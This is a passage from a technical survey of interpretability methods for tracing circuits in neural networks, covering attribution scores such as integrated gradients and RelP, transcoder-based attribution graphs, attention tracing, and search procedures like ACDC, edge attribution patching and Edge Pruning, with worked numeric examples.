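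The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit. Activation times gradient doesn't have it. Suppose the inputs of the three-unit network could go up to 2. At (2, 2), h₃ fires with an activation of 12 − 10 = 2. Activation times gradient gives each input 2 × 3 = 6, or 12 in total, because it ignores the bias. Along the path from (0, 0), h₃ is active only for the last sixth, so integrated gradients give each input 2 × 3 × 1/6 = 1, or 2 in total. Ablating either input to zero switches h₃ off, so ablation gives each input the full 2.

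Even an attribution that adds up correctly depends on a choice about how to share the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. Another established method changes the inputs one at a time, averages over every order, and gives each input half. They acknowledge that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. They also argue that their method is the only one that satisfies certain axioms, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It establishes uniqueness for other sets of axioms, within a class of attribution methods.

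Integrated gradients originally attributed an output to the network's inputs, but a circuit needs scores for hidden units. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance, the part of the inputs' attribution that flows through a given hidden unit. Arora and colleagues describe two later versions. Like conductance, "IG-inputs" moves the whole input along the path, but it multiplies the average gradient at the unit by the unit's total change. The result is close to conductance if the unit changes at a steady rate. "IG-activations" moves only the hidden unit. Arora and colleagues warn that such versions need not satisfy the original axioms, so the guarantees proved for inputs don't automatically apply when a circuit paper uses "integrated gradients".

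### RelP

RelP takes a different approach to curved functions. It keeps the model's normal output but changes the rules for the backward pass, so that on the given input the model behaves as if it were mostly linear. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, write the score as

E(u) = (ũ − u(x)) × ρ

where ρ replaces the ordinary gradient of the output score. (Here a positive number means that the replacement would raise the score, the opposite of the sign convention used above.) The coefficient ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes an output score backwards through the layers and divides it among the units.

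In a transformer, RelP relies mainly on four rules. Normalization layers divide the residual stream by its overall size, and one rule treats that size as a constant. Another treats attention weights as constants, so an edge through a head shows what information the head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

The third rule covers smooth activation functions such as SiLU, which is z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). RelP treats σ(z) as a constant when computing the gradient. At z = −1.28, SiLU outputs −0.28, but its slope is almost zero because it is near its minimum, so input times gradient gives nearly 0. RelP gives −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which matches the output.

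The last rule halves the gradient through products. In Llama, each MLP activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. If they are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each number by its gradient gives 12 for each, or 24 in total. Halving the gradient restores the total of 12. Arora and colleagues prove that with this rule the scores add up correctly through Llama's MLP layers, using a formula for those layers that has no biases. In the three-unit network, RelP is the same as activation times gradient, so at (2, 2) it would also give 6 and 6.

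Sundararajan and colleagues objected to LRP because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. That objection seems weaker for a graph of internal units, since the graph is meant to describe one particular implementation.

RelP can be far more accurate than ordinary gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, with the two names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. They measured the true effects in eight models by patching activations from one prompt into the other, then calculated how well each method's estimates correlated with those effects. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, ordinary gradients had almost no correlation with the true effects (0.006), while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP's advantage was greatest for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

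RelP doesn't help everywhere. Arora and colleagues also tried it in Llama 3.1 on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, with attention heads and MLP blocks as vertices. They call it the best method, but the area between its faithfulness curve and 1 averaged 0.08, the same as for edge attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients.

### Rescaling a unit

Weight graphs have a further problem. Multiply the incoming weights and bias of a ReLU unit by 10, and divide its outgoing weights by 10. For h₁ this gives

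h₁ = ReLU(20x₁ + x₂)

y = 0.1h₁ − h₂ + 5h₃

The unit's activation is now ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller, so the output is the same for every input. But the edges of h₁ now add up to 21.1 instead of 3.1, and h₁ replaces h₃ as the best connected hidden unit. One function can therefore have any number of weight graphs, and the best connected unit can differ between them.

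*Path-SGD* (2015) uses this property of ReLU networks to design a training method that rescaling doesn't affect. With ordinary training, two networks that compute the same function can compute very different ones after a single update. The scale of a unit's weights may therefore reflect how training went, but it doesn't show what the unit does.

One remedy is to multiply the weights along each path. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains that rescaling doesn't change these products. The path from x₁ through h₁ to y has a product of 2 × 1 before rescaling and 20 × 0.1 after it. When Filan and colleagues train networks to form clusters, they instead rescale every hidden unit after each training step so that the squares of its incoming weights and bias add up to 2. Neither remedy would deal with the silent unit, h₃. The paths through it have products of 15, and the second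 remedy would raise its outgoing weight from 5 to about 38.

Llama's neurons don't use ReLU, but their weights can also be rescaled without changing the model's output. Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which is a plain weighted sum, so one can multiply that sum's weights by ten and divide the neuron's outgoing weights by ten.

Correlations survive rescaling, and so do causal effects on the output: h₁ now contributes 20.5 × 0.1 = 2.05, as before. The effect on a hidden unit does change, because removing x₁ now lowers h₁ by 20 instead of 2. Arora and colleagues avoid this by dividing each edge by the target's activation and multiplying it by the target's attribution to the output:

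flow(s → t) = [E(s → t) / t(x)] × E(t → output)

An edge's flow is the part of the output attributable to paths through it. The edge from x₁ to h₁ has a flow of (2 / 2.05) × 2.05 = 2 before rescaling and (20 / 20.5) × 2.05 = 2 after it.

### Direct and total effects

In the three-unit network, an input can affect y only through a hidden unit. In a transformer, a neuron can directly affect any later layer, because each one reads the whole residual stream. Suppose a neuron u in layer 3 has an activation of 3 and writes it to the stream along the vector (2, 0, 1). If a neuron v in layer 20 reads the stream with weights (1, 1, −1), u contributes 3 × (2 + 0 − 1) = 3 to v's total. The sixteen layers in between add their own terms without removing this one, but they do affect the normalization before v, which rescales all the terms together.

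Neuron u can also influence v through the layers in between. Suppose a = 2, b = ReLU(3a) = 6, and v = 4a − b = 2. Setting a to zero while holding b at 6 lowers v from 2 to −6, so the direct effect of a is 8. If b is recomputed, it also falls to zero and v becomes 0, so the total effect is 2. The direct effect describes one edge, while the total effect combines every path from a to v. A graph with total effects on its edges would count the influence through b twice, once on the edge from a to v and again on the path through b.

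To compute direct effects with gradients, one blocks the backward pass through the MLP layers between the source and the target. Arora and colleagues do this for edges between neurons, and *ADAG* (2026), on automatic descriptions of attribution graphs, does the same. Gradients still flow through attention layers, so a "direct" effect can pass through attention heads but not through other MLP neurons.

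Yao and colleagues compared scoring neurons by their direct effect on the output with scoring them by their total effect. They consider both biased, because direct scores undervalue neurons that act through later MLP layers and total scores can credit two neurons for the same effect. In Pythia-1b, the two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 by both scores and by integrated gradients. The agreement with integrated gradients is some evidence that RelP's simplifications didn't produce the result. The choice between direct and total effects therefore made little difference to a small circuit but would have changed most of a large one.

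### Testing edges between neurons

Arora and colleagues compared ways of scoring edges on their subject-verb agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest attributions, computed the flow between each pair, and kept the largest flows. A neuron stayed in the circuit only if it had at least one incoming and one outgoing edge. They tried RelP with direct effects, RelP with total effects, and integrated gradients with ten steps. The paper calls the last method IG-inputs but gives the formula for IG-activations, so it isn't clear which version they tested.

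RelP with direct effects did best. Arora and colleagues report that it achieved a faithfulness of over 80% with about 100,000 edges, or 10% of the candidates, but the edge count and the 10% can't both be right. A thousand neurons form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and each pair can have an edge in only one direction, which agrees with their maximum of 500,000 candidates. Ten percent of that would be 50,000 edges. A count of 100,000 would be 20%, and possibly more, because neurons in the same layer can't have edges between them. The error doesn't affect which method did best, but either count means an average of at least 50 edges per neuron, far too many for anyone to read.

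The experiment may also provide weaker evidence about individual edges than it appears to. If Arora and colleagues set only the neurons outside the circuit to their averages, as in their test of neurons, a discarded edge between two remaining neurons still carried its signal. The result would then show that direct-effect scores are good at choosing which neurons to keep, but it wouldn't test whether the model can do without the discarded edges.

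## How an attribution graph of a language model is built

Even the best of these edge scores left at least 50 edges per neuron. In March 2025, Anthropic published a different method that produces a readable graph by replacing the model's neurons with learned features and drawing the graph for a single prompt and the token that follows it. Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. Several other groups have since rebuilt it for open models.

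### Training a cross-layer transcoder

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has one encoder, which reads the residual stream x at the feature's own layer, and a separate decoder for the MLP output of that layer and of each one after it. The feature activations in layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU leaves a total unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The reconstruction of the MLP output y(ℓ) adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

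ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′ → ℓ) a(ℓ′), for ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. One is the squared reconstruction error over all layers, and the other is a penalty on active features:

L_MSE = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

L_sparsity = λ Σ tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ)

The second sum runs over every feature i in every layer. W_dec,i is all of the feature's decoder vectors joined together, and λ and c are constants the researchers set. The tanh function rises quickly and then levels off just below 1, with a value of 0.46 at 0.5 and 0.995 at 3. A very active feature therefore adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is close to a count of the active features. Without the factor ‖W_dec,i‖, training could lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by making every activation ten times smaller and every decoder vector ten times larger.

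The largest transcoder for 18L has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but researchers can reuse it for any number of prompts.

### From replacement model to local replacement model

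The replacement model uses the reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs and keeps the original attention layers. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model for 18L chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The predictions differ partly because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors build up.

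A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the first one in three ways:

- It adds the reconstruction error y − ŷ on this prompt back in as a constant, at every layer and token position.
- It fixes the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model.
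- It fixes the denominators by which the normalization layers divide the residual stream.

The local version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The outputs would match even with a very bad transcoder, because the constants make up for its errors. The match is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones, and only perturbing them can test that.

Everything between one feature and the next is now linear, so a feature's total before its threshold is a weighted sum of the activations of earlier features, plus constants. RelP has to simplify the neurons' curved activation functions to get this linearity, but here the transcoder has replaced them.

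### Vertices and edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of nodes: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. An error node holds the constant that the local replacement model added at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains where the constant came from.

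The edge from a feature s to a feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × Σ d(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ → t) e(t)

Here a(s) is the activation of s, d(s, ℓ) is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e(t) is the encoder vector of t. The sum runs from the layer of s to the layer just before that of t. J is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix of gradients that describes how a change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the stream where t reads it. It is computed with MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators held constant. J includes every path through attention heads and residual connections but none through another MLP layer, so the edge measures a direct effect.

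For example, suppose s has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0) to one layer and (0.5, 1) to the next. If both vectors reach t unchanged and t's encoder vector is (1, 2), their dot products with it are 1 and 2.5, so the edge from s to t has a weight of 2 × (1 + 2.5) = 7.

One backward pass gives all the edges into one vertex. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which applies the method to Alibaba's Qwen3 models with per-layer transcoders, starts the pass for a feature from that feature's encoder vector. For a logit, it starts from the vector that converts the residual stream into the token's score, minus the average of these vectors over the vocabulary. It traces at most 7,500 features per prompt, choosing the most influential ones as it goes.

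Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed it with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, and then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other features represent being in the middle of an acronym. The word "National" has almost no influence on the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

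### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues compute how strongly each vertex influences the output along all paths, including indirect ones. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of all edges into the same target, so that the inputs of each vertex add up to 1. With these shares in a matrix A, whose rows are targets and whose columns are sources, the total influence is

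B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers paths of one edge, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. The series ends because the graph has no cycles, and the formula on the right gives its sum in one step.

For example, suppose a graph has three vertices: a token t, a feature f and the output y. The edge from t to f has weight 4, the edge from t to y has weight 1, and the edge from f to y has weight −3. All of f's input comes from t, so t's share of it is 1. The edges into y have absolute weights 1 and 3, so t supplies 0.25 of y's input and f supplies 0.75. The only two-edge path runs from t through f to y, and its strength is 1 × 0.75 = 0.75.

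| Target | A, from t | A, from f | B, from t | B, from f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

The total influence of t is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which ranks it first, although it would look much less important than f if we counted only its direct edge. Total influence ignores the signs of the effects. The token raises y by 1 directly and contributes to a path that lowers y, but both routes add to its influence. A vertex can therefore have a high score even if its effects on the output largely cancel out.

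Pruning first ranks the vertices by their influence on the logits and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target vertex's input by the target's influence, and keeps the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves 10% of the vertices and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose both thresholds by hand to get graphs of a manageable size.

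Two scores measure how much of the computation the features account for. If an error node also feeds f with an edge of 1, it supplies 0.2 of f's input and t supplies 0.8. The influence of t on y then falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, and the error node has the other 0.15. The replacement score is the share of the output that traces back to the prompt, which here is 0.85. The graph completeness score is more lenient. It is the fraction of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over all nodes with more weight on influential ones.

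For a pruned graph, the discarded vertices count as errors as well. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for another acronym:

| Influence kept | Vertices | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 of the 236 vertices lowers the score by only 0.04. Going from 55 vertices to 27 lowers it by 0.12, and by then over 40% of the input to the important vertices is unexplained.

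Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training the transcoder to use fewer features. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared this with pruning on GPT-2, in a joint replication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, and found that combining the two works best. They recommend training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones.

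### How the transcoder changes the shape of the graph

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". The average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. (In the three-vertex example, the direct path has a strength of 0.25 and the longer one 0.75, for an average of 1.75.)

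Much of the difference comes from repetition. In many models, the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so information written early makes up a smaller share of it unless later layers write it again. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each repeat, and their graph for this prompt contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer feature can write to all later layers, so the cross-layer graph reduces this path to features in layer 1.

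The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read and has fewer links where a missing feature could break the path. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model does work that way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents its mechanism. So we can't treat the number of steps in an attribution graph as the number of steps in the model's reasoning without knowing which kind of transcoder produced the graph.

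Path length also affects how much of a graph one can trace. On a prompt from a patent text, the cross-layer transcoder and the per-layer transcoders had similar graph completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). A rough calculation suggests that this is because longer paths lose more in total if about a fifth of the input is lost to errors at every step. With path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7, the shares left would be 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the replacement scores. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close fit may be partly luck.

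Lindsey and colleagues confirmed on GPT-2 that cross-layer transcoders generally do better than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, but not dramatically. They also warn that both kinds can "shatter" geometric structure. For example, earlier research found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of addition instead contain lookup-table features, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The training losses include no term for keeping a helix in one piece, so its absence from the graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one.

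### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of vertices, partly because of feature splitting, which is also why Haiku has no single feature for saying "during". In the acronym graph, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or capitalizations. For this prompt, it only matters that the word starts with D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them by hand into one "supernode". The boxes in their published diagrams are supernodes.

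Researchers group features into supernodes when the features respond to similar text, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. Ideally, the features in a supernode promote each other and push later vertices in the same direction. A feature need not match the supernode's label closely. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the supernode for Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

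Ameisen and colleagues concede that the grouping is subjective and probably loses information. They also leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features indicating that the prompt is a maths problem, so they don't measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagrams explain. The scores in the pruning table are for the graphs these diagrams are drawn from, and a diagram of six or seven boxes may explain far less.

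They tried automatic clustering too, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. *ADAG* (2026) also tries it, with neurons as vertices. It describes each neuron on each prompt by two lists of numbers: how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the likeliest next tokens. Two neurons belong together if they are similar on both lists. *ADAG* combines the two similarities, p and q, by setting negative values to zero and taking the harmonic mean, 2pq / (p + q). A pair with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores only 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. A pair with the same inputs but opposite effects on the output scores zero.

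*ADAG* averages these scores over prompts and then applies spectral clustering, a standard way to divide a graph into groups with strong internal connections. A person has to choose the number of groups. On questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, at most 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 14% for k-means, a simpler clustering method. The groups are similar in size but not sharply separated. With 64 groups, the silhouette score was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that clusters are compact and far apart.

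Language models then write a description of each group. Another model uses the description to predict the group's numbers, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true numbers. On supernodes that people had assembled earlier, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored 0.77 on average and an expert's scored 0.78. For effects on the output, the automatic descriptions scored 0.81 and the expert's 0.65. However, the comparison is biased towards the automatic descriptions, because *ADAG* picked the best of 20 using the same score.

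Ablating the groups gives more direct evidence. Llama 3.1 8B assigns "Austin" a probability of 96.5% as the answer to the Dallas question. Setting the neurons in a group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer. Most of the other groups had little effect when ablated individually. *ADAG* also found groups that affect the same model's response to a prompt that sometimes elicits harmful medical advice, which nobody had mapped by hand. Ablating one group of 13 neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%.

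*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique for the same purpose, which works on finished graphs of transcoder features.

### Errors, silenced features and attention

Grouping can simplify a graph but can't restore missing information. Error nodes are the most visible gap. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't find where the refusal features came from. The transcoder had presumably seen little text like this.

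An attribution graph omits inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found them by pairing prompts about known names, such as Jordan's, with prompts about unknown ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on at least one prompt of each pair. This works when researchers can think of the right comparison, but it isn't a general way to search tens of millions of inactive features.

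Combining many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Two features have a fixed "virtual weight" between them, which comes from their decoders and encoder alone, and many of the largest virtual weights join features that are never active together. To filter these out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight V by a measure of how active the source i is when the target j is active:

TWERA(i → j) = V(i, j) × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

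Here E is the average over a large body of text. A weight of 5 between two features that are never active together becomes 0, which is correct if the connection is accidental. But a weight of −5 also becomes 0 if the features are never active together because the first always suppresses the second, even though that connection is real.

The graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output show that the model copied the name. But because the attention patterns were fixed in advance, the graph can't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word, which is the interesting part. Research on much smaller models had already explained that this kind of copying happens when an attention head attends to a token that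 followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method could count as a step backwards in this respect.

### Tracing attention through pairs of features

Anthropic published a repair in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that a head computes a score for each pair of positions before it converts the scores into an attention pattern. The score is a product of the residual streams at the two positions:

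score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

The query position q receives information, the key position k is where that information might come from, and W_QK is a matrix of the head's weights. If each stream is written as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Suppose the query position has two active features, with activations of 2 and 1, and the key position has two, with activations of 3 and 1. If W_QK gives the two first features an interaction of 0.5, the two second features an interaction of 1, and the mixed pairs an interaction of 0, the score is 2 × 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 × 1 = 4, and three quarters of it comes from the first pair. With 200 active features at each position there would be 40,000 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues list the largest.

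One also has to know which attention heads carried each edge. Information can pass between two transcoder features several layers apart through one head or a series of heads. With 5 layers of 12 heads each, and the option of skipping any layer, there are 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes, not counting the token positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then involve each head at most once, and the part of the edge that passed through a head is called the "head loading".

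This choice puts the MLP layers back between the features, so attributions through them are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt. Paths also have to pass through every layer, so the graph loses the short paths that a cross-layer transcoder provides.

For "Aunt Sally", the new graph shows two stages. First, heads at "Sally" attend to the preceding "Aunt", because features for first names on "Sally" match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." on "Aunt". This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it has features both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for aunts' and uncles' names on "Sally", only where these heads read them, the model stopped repeating the name and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to do this for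 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

The best example of why head loadings are useful is a question about the colour of bananas. Haiku outputs "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, similar banana features feed the features behind the answer, so the vertices alone don't explain the difference, but the heads that carry the edges do. One set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer to "No". A graph that combined all the heads into one edge would have hidden this mechanism.

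The account is still incomplete. Heads divide their attention among positions, so a position with a score of 4 gets a lot of attention if the other scores are near 0 and very little if one of them is 9. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores at competing positions but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also leave out the effect of word order. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found that heads attend to the option on which "correct answer" features are active, but error nodes hid most of the computation that identified the correct option.

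### Extensions since then

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University represents attention as vertices in the graph. Its "complete replacement models" use transcoders for the MLP layers and a method called Lorsa for attention. Lorsa, described in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), replaces a layer's attention heads with a much larger number of simple ones, each of which writes along a single direction. Only a few of these heads are active on any token. Like a transcoder, Lorsa is trained to predict the layer's output from its input. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (April 2026), Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced a public tool that draws such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including a new version of the Dallas graph. For each attention vertex, the tool lists the pairs of features that made it attend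 where it did.

Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to attend to fewer tokens. Averaged over ten graphs, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions then accounted for 90% of the attribution on an edge. The graph describes the retrained model, however, which may not work like the original. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and look for a few interpretable dimensions in the space where queries and keys interact. These dimensions could replace long lists of feature pairs.

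*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds the graph in the usual way but traces it back from the score of a linear probe instead of a token's logit. A linear probe is a direction in the residual stream that indicates a concept. This makes it possible to study how the model comes to represent a concept that never appears in its output.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to images with Gemma 3 4B. A feature active on part of an image has no word next to it to suggest a label, so they used maps of the image encoder's attention to help interpret it. They still grouped the features by hand, which they consider more accurate than the automatic methods.

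Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, traced FLUX.1, a model that generates images from noise in several steps. Each graph explains one target feature at one position and one step, because an image has no single output like a next token. An image has so many positions that a typical graph has over 10,000 vertices. Merging all the positions of each feature reduces this to about 1,000. However, if a feature raises the target at one position and lowers it at another, the two effects can cancel and make the merged vertex look unimportant.

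## Search procedures and what they cost

Llama 3.1 8B has about 10¹¹ pairs of MLP neurons in different layers at a single token position. If each run of the model tested one pair, a cluster doing 1,000 runs a second would take about three years to test every pair on one prompt. Practical procedures therefore use coarser vertices, score many edges at once, or both.

### Testing edges one at a time

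ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) uses coarser vertices, which are attention heads and MLP blocks. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues built it to automate the patching experiments that researchers had been running by hand (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). If each head has separate query, key and value inputs, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and testing each one once would take 32 seconds at the same imaginary speed. Llama 3.1 8B, counted the same way, has about 1.6 million edges, which would take 27 minutes to test for one prompt and nearly two days for a hundred.

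*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, describes ACDC as working backwards from the output to the input. ACDC replaces the signal on each edge in turn with the signal from a contrasting prompt, then measures how much the output changes, usually by KL divergence. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit discovery, ACDC removes the edge if the metric stays within a set tolerance and otherwise keeps it. Working backwards saves tests because a component with no remaining outgoing edges can't affect the output, so its incoming edges don't need testing.

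ACDC's result can depend on the order of its tests. Suppose two heads supply the same signal and either is enough. Removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC drops it and then has to keep the second. If it tested them in the opposite order, it would keep the first instead.

Conmy and colleagues judged ACDC mainly by whether it could recover circuits that people had already found, and it recovered most of them. It also outlined a new circuit, a subgraph of GPT-2 small that predicts gendered pronouns.

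### Estimating every edge from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the separate tests with an estimate. Because the residual stream is a sum, patching the edge from u to v just adds the change in u's output to v's input. With x for the original prompt, x′ for the contrasting one and m for the metric, the estimated effect is

EAP(u → v) = [u(x′) − u(x)] · ∂m/∂v_in

The last term is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input, computed on x. For example, if the patch changes u's output by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, −1), the score is 1 + 1 = 2. One backward pass gives this gradient for every component, and the same gradient applies to all edges into v. EAP therefore needs only three passes per pair of prompts: a forward pass on each prompt and a backward pass on the original.

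The number of passes no longer depends on the size of the graph, but the number of scores still does. At four bytes each, scores for all 10¹¹ neuron pairs would take up about 400 GB. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by first picking 1,000 neurons and then scoring the edges between them.

Like other gradient estimates, EAP can be inaccurate when the metric is nonlinear. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, studied these errors for single components, where the same linear approximation applies. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many other components had errors of the same sign on that prompt, and each component's error tended to recur on other prompts for the same task.

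The Guided-AP correction measures a small sample of components exactly and adds the median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. If the sampled errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5, it adds 0.2, so the outlier doesn't distort the correction. It then uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 measurements per layer in Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same amount of time to measure only the components with the largest estimates.

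Guided-AP can also estimate each component's typical error from earlier prompts. For factual completion, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%, but the method needs a few thousand prompts before it saves more computation than its initial measurements use. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

EAP-IG replaces the single gradient with integrated gradients, and *CircuitKIT* recommends it as the default. It is faster than ACDC, but its circuits can be less faithful at the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two methods on five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept only 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become comparably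 faithful.

### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns the search into a training problem. Each edge gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and component v receives

v_in = Σ [z(u, v) × u(x) + (1 − z(u, v)) × u(x′)]

where the sum runs over all earlier components u. A mask of 1 lets the original signal through, and a mask of 0 replaces it with the contrasting one. The model's own weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts all the masks to minimize

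loss = task loss + λ × (number of edges kept)

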